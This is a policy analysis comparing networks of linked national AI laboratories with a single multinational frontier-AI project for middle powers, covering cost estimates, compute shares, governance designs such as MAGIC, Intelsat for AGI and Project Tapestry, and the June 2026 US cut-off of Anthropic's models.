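# Linked national AI laboratories or one multinational project: coordination costs and benefit sharing

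## What is being compared, and what it costs

Middle powers, such as France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, are countries with real AI resources but far fewer than the United States or China. None has yet independently built a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best general capability available at the time. They could join forces in two ways. Each could keep its own national laboratory and cooperate with the others by informal agreement, or all could put money, staff and computers into a single multinational project. The two arrangements differ in their coordination costs and in how members share the results. Governments could treat this choice as distant until June 2026, when the United States cut foreign users off from an American company's best models.

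On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It offered Fable, with strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

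The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the finding came from Amazon. Anthropic disputed the finding's importance, saying that several weaker models found the same software flaws when it repeated the test. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has not published a detailed account of its own. On 26 June officials let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned worldwide on 1 July.

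Foreign users therefore lost the models for nineteen days. The terms for restoring access matter more than the length of the cut-off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to confine its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026) points out that the cut-off came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington does not seem to have been targeting those countries. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written within days of the order, called them collateral damage of a domestic dispute, though that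 offers them little reassurance. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". By September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was inviting India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*.

### How a frontier model is made

To train and run AI models, a developer first needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the chips process a very large body of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model predicts that data well. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks, languages, users and rules of conduct. The finished product is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file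 can copy and run it.

Running the model for users costs money every time somebody asks it something. Training does not work that way. An Oxford-led memo with 29 authors, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, builds its economics on this difference: the cost of use grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training has nothing to do with it. If training costs F, the model has n users and serving each of them costs c, then the average cost per user is

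F/n + c

and pooling works on the first term only. Take a training run of $2.8 billion, the memo's projection for 2027. A country with 20 million users would pay $140 for each of them. Ten such countries sharing one run would pay $14. The serving cost c stays where it was. (The user numbers are an illustration; the division is the point.)

Training is a fixed cost in that it doesn't depend on the number of users, but it recurs, because last year's frontier models are no longer at the frontier and each new generation has so far cost more than the one before. The fixed cost also includes more than the final training run. Leicht warns against the figures of a few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1. Such a figure can be right for the final run and still leave out the earlier experiments, the growing cost of post-training, and the AI coding agents that a modern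 laboratory runs in-house to speed up its research.

### The two arrangements

Five features separate the arrangements.

| | Linked national laboratories | Single multinational project |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government funds its own laboratory | All members pay into one budget, in cash or in kind |
| Who decides | Each laboratory's own management; a joint step needs the consent of everyone who takes part | One management, answerable to the member states together |
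| Who employs the staff | The national laboratories | The project |
| Where the machines stand | In each country, under national control | At one site or several, under the project's control |
| What binds the parties | Usually a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that states intentions and rarely binds in law | A treaty, or the statutes of a jointly owned company or agency |

A proposal is a single project if one management can move money and chips between its sites, however many there are. Data centres in five countries can therefore form a single project, though whether one model can be trained across such distances is a separate, technical question. Two laboratories that answer to different ministries are linked laboratories, even if they are on the same street.

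Most real proposals fall somewhere between the columns. Abecassis and colleagues want a "semi-distributed" partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough good researchers work in one place. Members could contribute equipment, staff or services in place of some cash, and would receive the benefits through licences. Leicht's design is closer to the right-hand column. It would resemble a private AI company, with a small, powerful founding team and offices in several cities. Member governments would own shares, and each would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company but would stay out of its technical work. Both designs have a single management, but they differ in how much each country keeps at home.

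The left-hand column gets much less attention in this literature. Abecassis and colleagues compare four options for a middle power: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions, and joining a multinational partnership. Their national champions are companies that each country supports separately, at high cost and with duplicated infrastructure. The memo's assessment of these companies does not necessarily apply to champions that share data, methods or staff under an agreement.

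### What the cost estimates count

The published figures run from half a billion dollars to half a trillion. Most of that spread comes from what people chose to count.

The low-end cost estimates are Abecassis and colleagues' projections for the world's most expensive training run in a given year and for the most expensive single computing cluster.

| Projected cost, in billions of US dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
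|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The first row starts from an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. The estimate includes electricity and a share of the hardware's price but not salaries. The second row starts from the $3 billion cost of the hardware for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. Adding the rows would count some hardware twice. A leading developer may do several such training runs and hardware builds in a year, so neither row is an annual budget.

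These are extrapolations, and the memo repeats a warning from its data source, the research institute Epoch AI, that the method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations". The memo also lists much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.1 billion in the table, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

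Leicht instead estimates the cost of a whole programme that starts from nothing and tries to reach the frontier. His guess is $500 billion over four years. Compute accounts for $275–300 billion, enough for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Another $80 billion goes on what he calls political insulation, and $65 billion on staff, including $2.5 billion shared by a founding group of about seven people. He sets aside $25 billion for buying existing AI firms and another $25 billion for renting machines until the project's own are ready. Energy and grid improvements come to $13 billion, and access to foreign coding agents to $3 billion. These items total $486–511 billion. He says his compute numbers might be off by a lot, and he defends only their order of magnitude.

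The two estimates are compatible because they cover different amounts of computing. Even if a project bought the Blueprint's leading cluster anew every year from 2025 to 2028, it would spend about $40 billion on hardware, roughly a seventh of Leicht's compute line. Leicht assumes that a serious contender needs roughly as much compute as one major American laboratory has already scheduled, and that most of those chips will be used for research rather than final training runs. If he is right, the lower figures cover only one component of the cost, but they are the better estimates if a project can manage with much less research compute. A third estimate, close to $600 billion over a decade, comes from the Center for European Policy Analysis via GZERO Media. It covers European sovereignty in cloud computing as well as AI, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a model.

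Epoch AI put the world's capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. Leicht's programme averages $125 billion a year, about an eighth of that. This comparison makes the incumbents look slightly larger than they are, because much of their hardware serves customers and, according to Epoch AI, a lot of the world's AI compute is held outside the top laboratories. By Leicht's figures, Anthropic alone pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster.

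### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest estimate by country, based on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for everyone else. The estimate dates from October 2026 and includes chips made in China. Epoch AI's older count of known computing clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters, China 15% and the rest of the world a tenth. Abecassis and colleagues rely on that count and assign the European Union 5%. Measured by electrical capacity, the United States had 67% of AI-oriented data centres in 2024, and *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that its share will rise to 73% by 2030, with Britain third at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 35.3 for the United States.

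The methods differ and none is exact, but together they suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the two leaders.

A machine's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions, because customers can rent many of these systems from anywhere. Ownership is even more lopsided than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Some of the machines in Europe or Japan therefore belong to American firms, and a government there could not simply assign them to a joint project.

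Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI research, puts the world's total compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Even the generous 18% share for countries outside the United States and China comes to about 3.1 million. Leicht's project calls for 3 million Blackwell chips, each more powerful than an H100, so by this estimate it would need more compute than all those countries have combined. This does not rule the project out, because it would not need all the chips at once and the world's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. But a coalition on this scale could not rely on pooling what its members already have, and would have to buy chips, mostly from one American supplier.

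### What members lose by coordinating, and what they gain

These estimates give little information about coordination cost, which is the money, time and quality that partners lose because they must agree, fit their work together and check on one another.

Part of the work of coordination is bargaining. Ministers and lawyers have to settle who pays what, who votes and where the buildings go. Leicht expects difficult negotiations over where his project is based. A single project does most of this bargaining before it starts, whereas linked laboratories skip the large initial negotiation and bargain over each joint step.

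Fitting the parts together is more of an engineering problem. Data cleaned by one team must work with another team's training software, and chips that a member contributes in kind must work with the other members' chips. This work increases as the partners share more.

Duplication raises costs mainly for linked laboratories. The Blueprint projects that a leading run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, so four laboratories that each paid for one would spend $11.2 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for a single project. Not all of the extra spending would be wasted, because researchers can learn more from four runs than from one.

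Delay does more harm to a joint AI project than to most joint ventures because leading training runs keep getting more expensive. A physics laboratory that opens late can still find the particle it was built to detect. But if the price of a leading run grows 2.4-fold a year, a coalition that spends six extra months negotiating will pay about 55% more for one.

Partners also need to monitor one another, to know that the others have delivered what they promised, that nobody has leaked the weights, and that nobody is preparing to leave. Leicht takes the risk of a member leaving seriously, because Washington could offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls to do so. He proposes that members commit most of their resources in advance, in a form that a defector could not take back. His $80 billion for political insulation is also the closest figure in either estimate to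 a cost of coordination. It would pay for electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and direct dividends, to keep voters and wavering governments on board, and he calls it "effectively a package of bribes". Most of it is meant to address domestic opposition, which a purely national laboratory would face too, so only part of it should count as a cost of making the project multinational.

The arrangement also brings benefits, which members have to divide by some rule. Access means a guaranteed right to use the model, whatever a foreign government decides. The June order put this benefit in doubt. Income means licence fees and the value of shares in the project. Contracts go to the firms that build the data centres, supply the power and write the software, and governments care about them a great deal because voters can see them. Know-how is what the staff learn. In frontier AI it consists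 mostly of trade secrets, as Abecassis and colleagues note, so the usual rules for sharing patents would leave out much of what is valuable. Control is the power to decide what the model may do, who may use it, and who holds a copy of the weights.

Some of these goods are easier to share than others. One member's access takes little from another's if there are enough chips for both, and two countries can have the same know-how at once. But a construction contract that goes to Spain does not go to Canada, and each new vote on the council dilutes the existing ones. Leicht would separate the two kinds by letting countries outside the core pay for guaranteed access, one level below the members' own, without getting a full vote.

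## The case for one multinational project

Advocates of a single multinational project fall into two groups. One wants middle powers to catch up with the United States and China, which would add a developer to the frontier. The other fears what competing developers will do as they get close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), and wants only one developer left. The two organisations look similar on paper, but the first has to move fast to achieve its purpose, whereas the second is meant partly to make it possible to slow down.

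### A coalition that catches up

Abecassis and colleagues begin by arguing that a country without its own frontier model faces a choice between dependency and weakness. If it buys access to American or Chinese models, it becomes dependent. The supplier's government can cut off the service, copy sensitive data or keep the best capabilities at home, and the supplier's choices about how a model should behave affect every application that customers build on it. If the country holds back from foreign models, its economy, science and armed forces fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues expect this weakness to get worse once AI speeds up AI research. The American order of June 2026, seven months after the memo appeared, made dependency much harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

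Open models, whose weights anyone can download, could reduce a government's dependence on foreign developers because nobody can switch off a file it already has, but Abecassis and colleagues raise two main doubts about relying on them. Licences can forbid the uses a state cares about most (Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military ones). They also expect security agencies in the leading countries to press developers to stop publishing the best models as these become more dangerous. The memo puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at more than six months in one passage and at three months, for some capabilities, in another. Neither gap seems large enough to justify a project costing tens of billions of dollars, so the argument depends mainly on the forecast that developers will stop publishing their best models.

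The remaining option is to build a model, and the obvious way to do that is to back a national company. Abecassis and colleagues expect such companies to stay behind the frontier because each has only a fraction of the available resources. A national company may also need so much foreign capital that it only partly protects its country's independence. The usual example is the French company Mistral. In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 design for the European Union published by the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues pointed out that most of Mistral's funding came from American venture capital. Leicht thinks top researchers regard Europe's and Canada's existing AI firms as failed players, so his project would buy about half of them for their people and data, with little regard for how they were organised. He also does not think private investors could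 fund the project, because it would be too large for all the venture capital markets in his coalition combined.

The governments would pool their resources, starting with compute. Abecassis and colleagues point to the German supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 AI chips, and to five "gigafactories" that the EU plans to equip by 2027 with more than 100,000 chips each. According to their chart, the known clusters of the G7 countries without the United States came to only 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, so members would mostly be pooling planned capacity. Even if all five gigafactories opened on time, their 500,000 or so chips would be a sixth of the 3 million in Leicht's plan.

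The figures for talent are more encouraging, though the main one overstates how many top researchers a coalition could draw on. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 work in or come from a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think a joint project with good salaries and a purpose could "call home" many of them. But the count would include someone born in France who has spent a whole career in California, and it includes researchers from countries that might not join. Their better evidence is Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly, they think, because it had too few leading researchers. If so, attracting those researchers would give a joint project an advantage that money alone does not buy. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of the AI researchers who attended graduate school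 in Europe still work there, but they suspect that Europe keeps far fewer of the very best, to whom American companies offer millions of dollars in shares.

Pooling data helps least, because most of the text that developers train on is already public. The expensive part is expert labelling, in which developers pay specialists to write or grade examples. Members could split that cost and add data from their own industries.

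#### Three designs

These arguments support pooling in general, and the proposals differ on what sort of organisation should do it.

| | Members | Who decides | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers with AI talent and compute; no founders named | Appointed managers with a free hand, under member states' oversight; voting rules left to the founders | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of members |
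| Juijn and colleagues | The EU, and later like-minded countries | Separate heads for research, infrastructure and politics; the governments' role left to a later paper | One talent hub and one to five computing hubs |
| Leicht | The EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea if they change their minds about relying on Washington | Founders, as in a private company; one senior liaison, or "czar", from each government | Offices in several cities, data centres in several countries |

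Juijn and colleagues make the fullest case for concentration. Good AI researchers are scarce and learn from one another, so a project that scatters them loses much of the benefit of hiring them. Computing hubs can be elsewhere, near cheap and steady power, much as American firms keep their researchers in California and many of their machines in Arizona. They oppose spreading the machines across every member state, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data at very high speed. They also describe the results of European compromises as of 2024. Sixteen governments were sharing a budget of under €100 million to train models in their own languages. The EU's shared supercomputing programme had divided its money so widely that it could buy no more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's next superchips for any single machine, while Google had ordered 400,000.

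Leicht proposes spreading the project's offices across several places because researchers differ in where they want to live and because he does not want the whole project inside one jurisdiction. Each liaison would be a politician of ministerial or similar rank, with a team of AI policy specialists modelled on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The liaisons would warn the company when it was about to cross a government's red line, and warn the government when it was hindering the company.

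#### Matching the leaders or going round them

The proposals differ on how a project with fewer chips than its rivals could reach the frontier, and this difference matters more than where its staff work.

Juijn and colleagues do not think Europe can win with current methods, because American companies have more experience, better machines and years of confidential know-how. They propose that Europe instead fund three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits. The budget of €30–35 billion over three years would still buy 200,000 superchips, because any approach that works will need scaling up and because good researchers go where the computers are. Their case therefore depends on there being a better method that the leading companies have overlooked and a public institute can find.

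Leicht calls such hopes long shots. He expects a laboratory with plenty of compute to find any new method first, so he would copy the one approach that has produced frontier models. His argument depends on the United States allowing Nvidia to sell chips to a project designed to end its members' reliance on American AI. If the sales go through and the rest of the plan goes well, he expects a first rudimentary model within months of the first clusters opening, and a frontier model perhaps two years after the project's launch.

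Abecassis and colleagues propose combining many small experiments with a few large training runs. They cite Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that clever design can make up for lower spending. But they describe both firms' results as "below but comparable to" the frontier, which is where they expect national champions to end up. The examples show that a well-run company can get close to the frontier with less money, but not that a coalition would close the remaining gap. The whole argument for a joint project over separate ones depends on a coalition being able to do that.

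Abecassis and colleagues think a project that fell just short of the frontier would still be worth a good deal, because its members would keep the returning researchers, the data, the machines and a government that understands AI. Juijn and colleagues add that the project could rent out its chips. Leicht thinks such a project would do almost nothing to solve the original problem. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a second-rate substitute won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. But the June cut-off fits neither of his cases, because it was temporary, and a government with its own model six months behind the frontier could have kept its services running in the meantime.

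#### Too slow, or never agreed

Critics say that a body owned by several governments would move too slowly for this industry. Abecassis and colleagues concede that long searches for consensus have hampered earlier multinational projects, and that precedents such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would need considerable changes to be fast enough. They propose a streamlined structure in which appointed leaders run the organisation under the supervision of member states. Juijn and colleagues want entrepreneurial leaders, including a head of infrastructure who would probably have to come from a large technology company. Both groups give a sensible description of a fast organisation, but neither says who would appoint these leaders or who could overrule them, and governments are likely to spend their time arguing about those questions.

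Leicht relies on a small core of members and on strict limits on what paying outsiders and government officials can decide. This would probably help, although one of the three members he lists, the EU, is made up of 27 governments.

He has much less to say to people who think that governments would never agree to it, because he mostly shares their view. He writes that some readers will take his essay as a plan and others as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that the idea fails because of what it would require. Near the end he sides with the second reading and says that none of this will happen in the real world. He would rather see middle powers negotiate access to American models and use them well, and would turn to the project only if that failed. He should not count as a straightforward supporter, even though his version of the plan is the most detailed.

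Juijn and colleagues were more hopeful. They compared their budget with the EU's programme for the chip industry and recalled that the EU had borrowed more than €700 billion during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also cited a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". They thought her record made the idea credible. Two years later Leicht accused the Commission of watering down good ideas, including the gigafactories and its frontier AI initiative, until little ambition was left. Macron's appeal of September 2026 has not yet led to a treaty or a budget.

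### One developer, for safety's sake

Supporters of a single multinational project begin with the race between developers. When several are close together, any one that pauses for a few months to test a model may fall behind, so each has a reason to cut testing short. A developer far ahead of the rest, or one with no legal competitors, could pause without that risk. It could also guard one set of weights in a few buildings instead of relying on half a dozen companies to guard theirs.

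In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that international bodies might have an important part in making sure advanced AI benefits humanity. That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the strictest version so far in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit on their own customers. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could carry on as before. Inside MAGIC, researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would move on to more capable ones only if they succeeded.

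In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, favours a gradual merger into one project. Security comes first, because a project that pooled its secrets before it could protect them could lose them all in one theft. Companies and governments would first develop chips and data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would then work together on safety, testing one another's models and agreeing on how much risk to accept. They would combine their computers, engineers and trade secrets only in the third step, to build systems well beyond human ability. In the fourth, they would share the results around the world, often as smaller and weaker models.

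The most detailed proposal is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which includes a draft treaty. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and compares it with three alternatives. An American government project would be quicker and have fewer people who could leak its secrets, but it could leave one country, or one leader, with unchecked power. Regulated private companies would innovate more but also race each other more. A United Nations project would have greater legitimacy, but he thinks it less feasible and worries about what authoritarian governments would demand in return. He tentatively concludes that the international project is the best feasible option, though his main doubts are about its novelty, its bureaucracy and the power it would concentrate.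 He thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project at least a temporary monopoly and preventing the leading country from using it to become a dictatorship.

| | Members | Who decides | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs the treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as sponsors | No voting rule | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore |
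| Brundage | Companies and countries, led at first by the United States; eventually everyone | Undecided; wider consent for weightier decisions, and perhaps some people chosen by lot | Highly secure data centres, possibly in several places |
| Forethought | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | Weighted votes with an American majority; two-thirds of the votes and of the founders for major decisions | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding countries |

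The United States could win ordinary votes alone, and much of the restraint on it would come from the rule that major decisions need the support of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the plan but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. He says that many of his details are surely wrong.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a joint laboratory as part of a larger system. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards, a laboratory for joint research and a mechanism for settling disputes. A core group of countries could begin, and the rules should eventually apply to all. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) then designed the laboratory and compared it with a purely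 national "AGI Manhattan Project". They based its operating rules and decision-making partly on those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. Unlike pathogens, however, model weights can leave a laboratory over a network. The design is meant for a future in which governments are willing to coordinate ambitiously, and it depends more on that willingness than on any detail of the laboratory.

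#### Few members or many

A small group of countries can agree quickly, but a multinational project can have a monopoly only if it includes every country that could otherwise build a rival. All these plans face this conflict, and it is most severe in the case of China.

MacAskill prioritizes speed in choosing the project's nine founding countries. Five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves out Taiwan so that China is more likely to join later. He admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict. Brundage would also start with American allies but thinks nobody can postpone the question of China for long. In *The Case for a Joint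 U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) include both the United States and China from the start, and argue that jointly backing the world's best laboratory would serve both countries better than racing.

Countries outside the project need some reason to stay out of the race. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, those that train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. His limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, which was already strict when proposed. Juijn and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 10²⁵ operations, ten times what MAGIC would have allowed outside the project.

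MAGIC's argument depends most on that limit on compute. Hausenloy and colleagues chose compute because inspectors can find and count chips, but not ideas. They accept that better algorithms will let people build dangerous models with less compute, and they would lower the limit in response. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and require more policing. Brundage's argument depends less on a ban and more on a lead. His project could slow down only while nobody outside it is close behind, and he concedes that how long it could do so would depend on the number and skill of those outsiders.

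MacAskill's plan depends on the United States joining the project and then keeping its word once the project has built AGI, when half the data centres would be in the country. He would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. He would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The plan might bring AGI sooner, since he wants training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts this because a project with a big lead can choose when to stop.

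#### Why anyone would agree

Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could ban large training runs at home and then turn their bans into a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had a substitute for those chemicals, while MAGIC, the proposed multinational project, would have to invent its substitute after the ban was in force.

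Brundage wrote before the second Trump administration's AI policy was clear, and his plan does not assume a sudden change of mind. One company might put 1% of its compute into the project, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Each step would carry little risk, and members could commit only if enough others joined. Countries would gain access to the technology and a say in its use, and companies might prefer a merger to nationalisation. This is probably the most practical suggestion in the safety proposals, because it lets the parties find out whether they trust one another before they share anything dangerous. It works less well for trade secrets than for compute, since a company can withdraw its chips but cannot take back what its rivals have learned.

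MacAskill concentrates on why Washington would join. It would share the cost, secure its supply of chips, attract foreign researchers and still control most decisions. Its partners could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking machines, closing their markets or starting a rival "Airbus for AGI". Middle powers might start such a catch-up project so that the United States would pay them to stop. MacAskill acknowledges that much of this sounds far-fetched today, but he thinks it would sound different if leaders came to believe that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly and that whoever got there first could disempower everyone else. He writes that this belief would make an international project more likely. However, he thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would not put them in the frame of mind his plan needs. He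 wants the details ready in case a shock changes their minds.

The charge of bureaucracy is harder for this camp to answer than for the other, because a slow monopoly might fall behind an illegal rival and lose the lead that justified it. In response, MacAskill proposes contracting development out to an existing company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and settling most questions by simple majority. Brundage concedes that his project could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy. He recommends voting rules that don't limit every decision to what the most reluctant member will accept, a narrow remit that leaves jobs like chipmaking to private firms, and a plan for winding the project up if it fails.

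Hausenloy and colleagues want development to be somewhat slow, and MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not show that the next model was safe. They worry about the quality of the research, and grant that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed site. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would sacrifice some security and control.

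## The case for linked national laboratories

Hausenloy and colleagues keep a network of separate laboratories as a fallback, but others want one from the start because they care more about control than about cost. A government with its own laboratory keeps its data and machines in its own country and decides what its model may do and who may use it, and no council of member states can outvote it on any of these matters.

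Separate laboratories can also start working together quickly. On 1 July 2026 a memorandum of understanding took effect between Japan's National Institute of Informatics, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay and a non-profit, the BharatGen Technology Foundation. The Japanese institute takes part in LLM-jp, a project that opens its models, training data and tests to researchers. BharatGen uses Indian government money to build models for at least 22 Indian languages. According to IIT Bombay (2026), the partners will work on models that handle scientific texts in many languages and on AI agents that read papers and patents, and will exchange researchers, students and datasets. The two governments referred to the agreement in a joint summit statement, but the institutions made it themselves. The National Institute of Informatics' *NII Concludes a Memorandum of Understanding* (2026)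 mentions no common budget, management or site. The agreement links two model builders directly, though such a loose agreement is also easy to neglect.

Linked laboratories avoid most of the opening negotiation that a single project needs. According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings, EU members are already competing over whose national champion will lead and whose data everyone will use. Brookings sees these disputes as a reason for Europe to overcome its divisions, while supporters of linked laboratories would rather avoid them.

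Separate laboratories also spread the risk of failure. If one fails, the others can carry on and perhaps hire its staff. In a joint project, every member suffers if the head backs the wrong method or the country that hosts the machines elects a hostile government.

### Project Tapestry

The fullest current attempt to link national model builders is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) launched on 8 April. The AI Alliance is a non-profit coalition of 205 organisations in 29 countries, chaired by Anthony Annunziata of IBM, with Turing Award winner Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. According to the project's main web page, *Project Tapestry*, the goal is a shared model better than any other in the world, from which each partner can make a version that it owns.

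About 30 people planned Project Tapestry in Paris in May. Like Abecassis and colleagues, they reject both dependence on foreign laboratories and purely national efforts, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*. They offer Tapestry as a third option. Its "N + 1" design has N national or institutional nodes that share one base model.

A central team first chooses or trains the base model. Each national laboratory continues training a copy on local data, using its own machines, and can then send back the weight changes without sending the data. Reviewers merge the changes they accept into the base model, which goes back to the laboratories for another round. Each laboratory does its own post-training and decides where to use the resulting model.

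Partners can choose how openly to share their data. They may publish it, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, or keep it on their own machines and return only weight changes. They may also use it in their own version of the model and share nothing.

Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, calls the principle behind this "anti-capture". He wants to protect partners from losing what they helped to build when somebody else changes strategy, and to do so "through the architecture and not just policy". The architecture does offer some protection, since nobody can take back a base model that a node has already copied, but it cannot guarantee the node a good next version or a fair review of its contributions. Dean Wampler, who helps lead the technical design, proposes to borrow from open-source software, where maintainers review each contribution, keep a record of every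 version and can undo harmful changes. The people with those review rights would have considerable power over the shared model.

Keeping data at its home site does not guarantee secrecy, because a model can memorise pieces of its training data and reproduce them for outsiders. Wampler listed this among the hard problems at a later AI Alliance event, along with merging the updates and handling different hardware at each site.

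Tapestry is still a linked-laboratory arrangement, because no central management can move the partners' money or chips. But it goes further than the Japanese–Indian memorandum, since the partners would be updating the same model weights. In September 2026 the partners reported a first, small training test across India, Australia and the United States.

Project Tapestry's membership falls well short of its ambition. The AI Alliance names five participants: BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and two companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Three more organisations are joining for the autumn's work: OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, Common Crawl, which archives the web, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Of these eight, only BharatGen is a government-backed national model builder. In June the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen would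 anchor India's part in the project. Vietnam has committed to less so far. After its leaders met Tapestry's in New York, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reported only "an intention to collaborate" on a Vietnamese model. Staff from the Swiss, Singaporean and Emirati model-building efforts took part in the Paris workshop, but the project's web page does not list their institutions as members.

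Tapestry divides its work among eight provisional groups, which AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the technical website, describes as follows.

| Work group | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| Base model training | Which open model to start from, and when the consortium can train its own |
| Data governance | Licences, origin and quality of data, and limits on moving it |
| Deployment and adoption | How partners turn weights into products that people can use |
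| Evaluation certification | What evidence partners must give for claims about ability, safety or cultural fit |
| Governance and participation | How partners join, contribute and decide |
| Infrastructure and operations | How one system runs on many kinds of machine and network |
| Security and privacy | How to stop weight updates from leaking private data |
| Sovereign alignment | How a node adapts the base to its own language, values and institutions |

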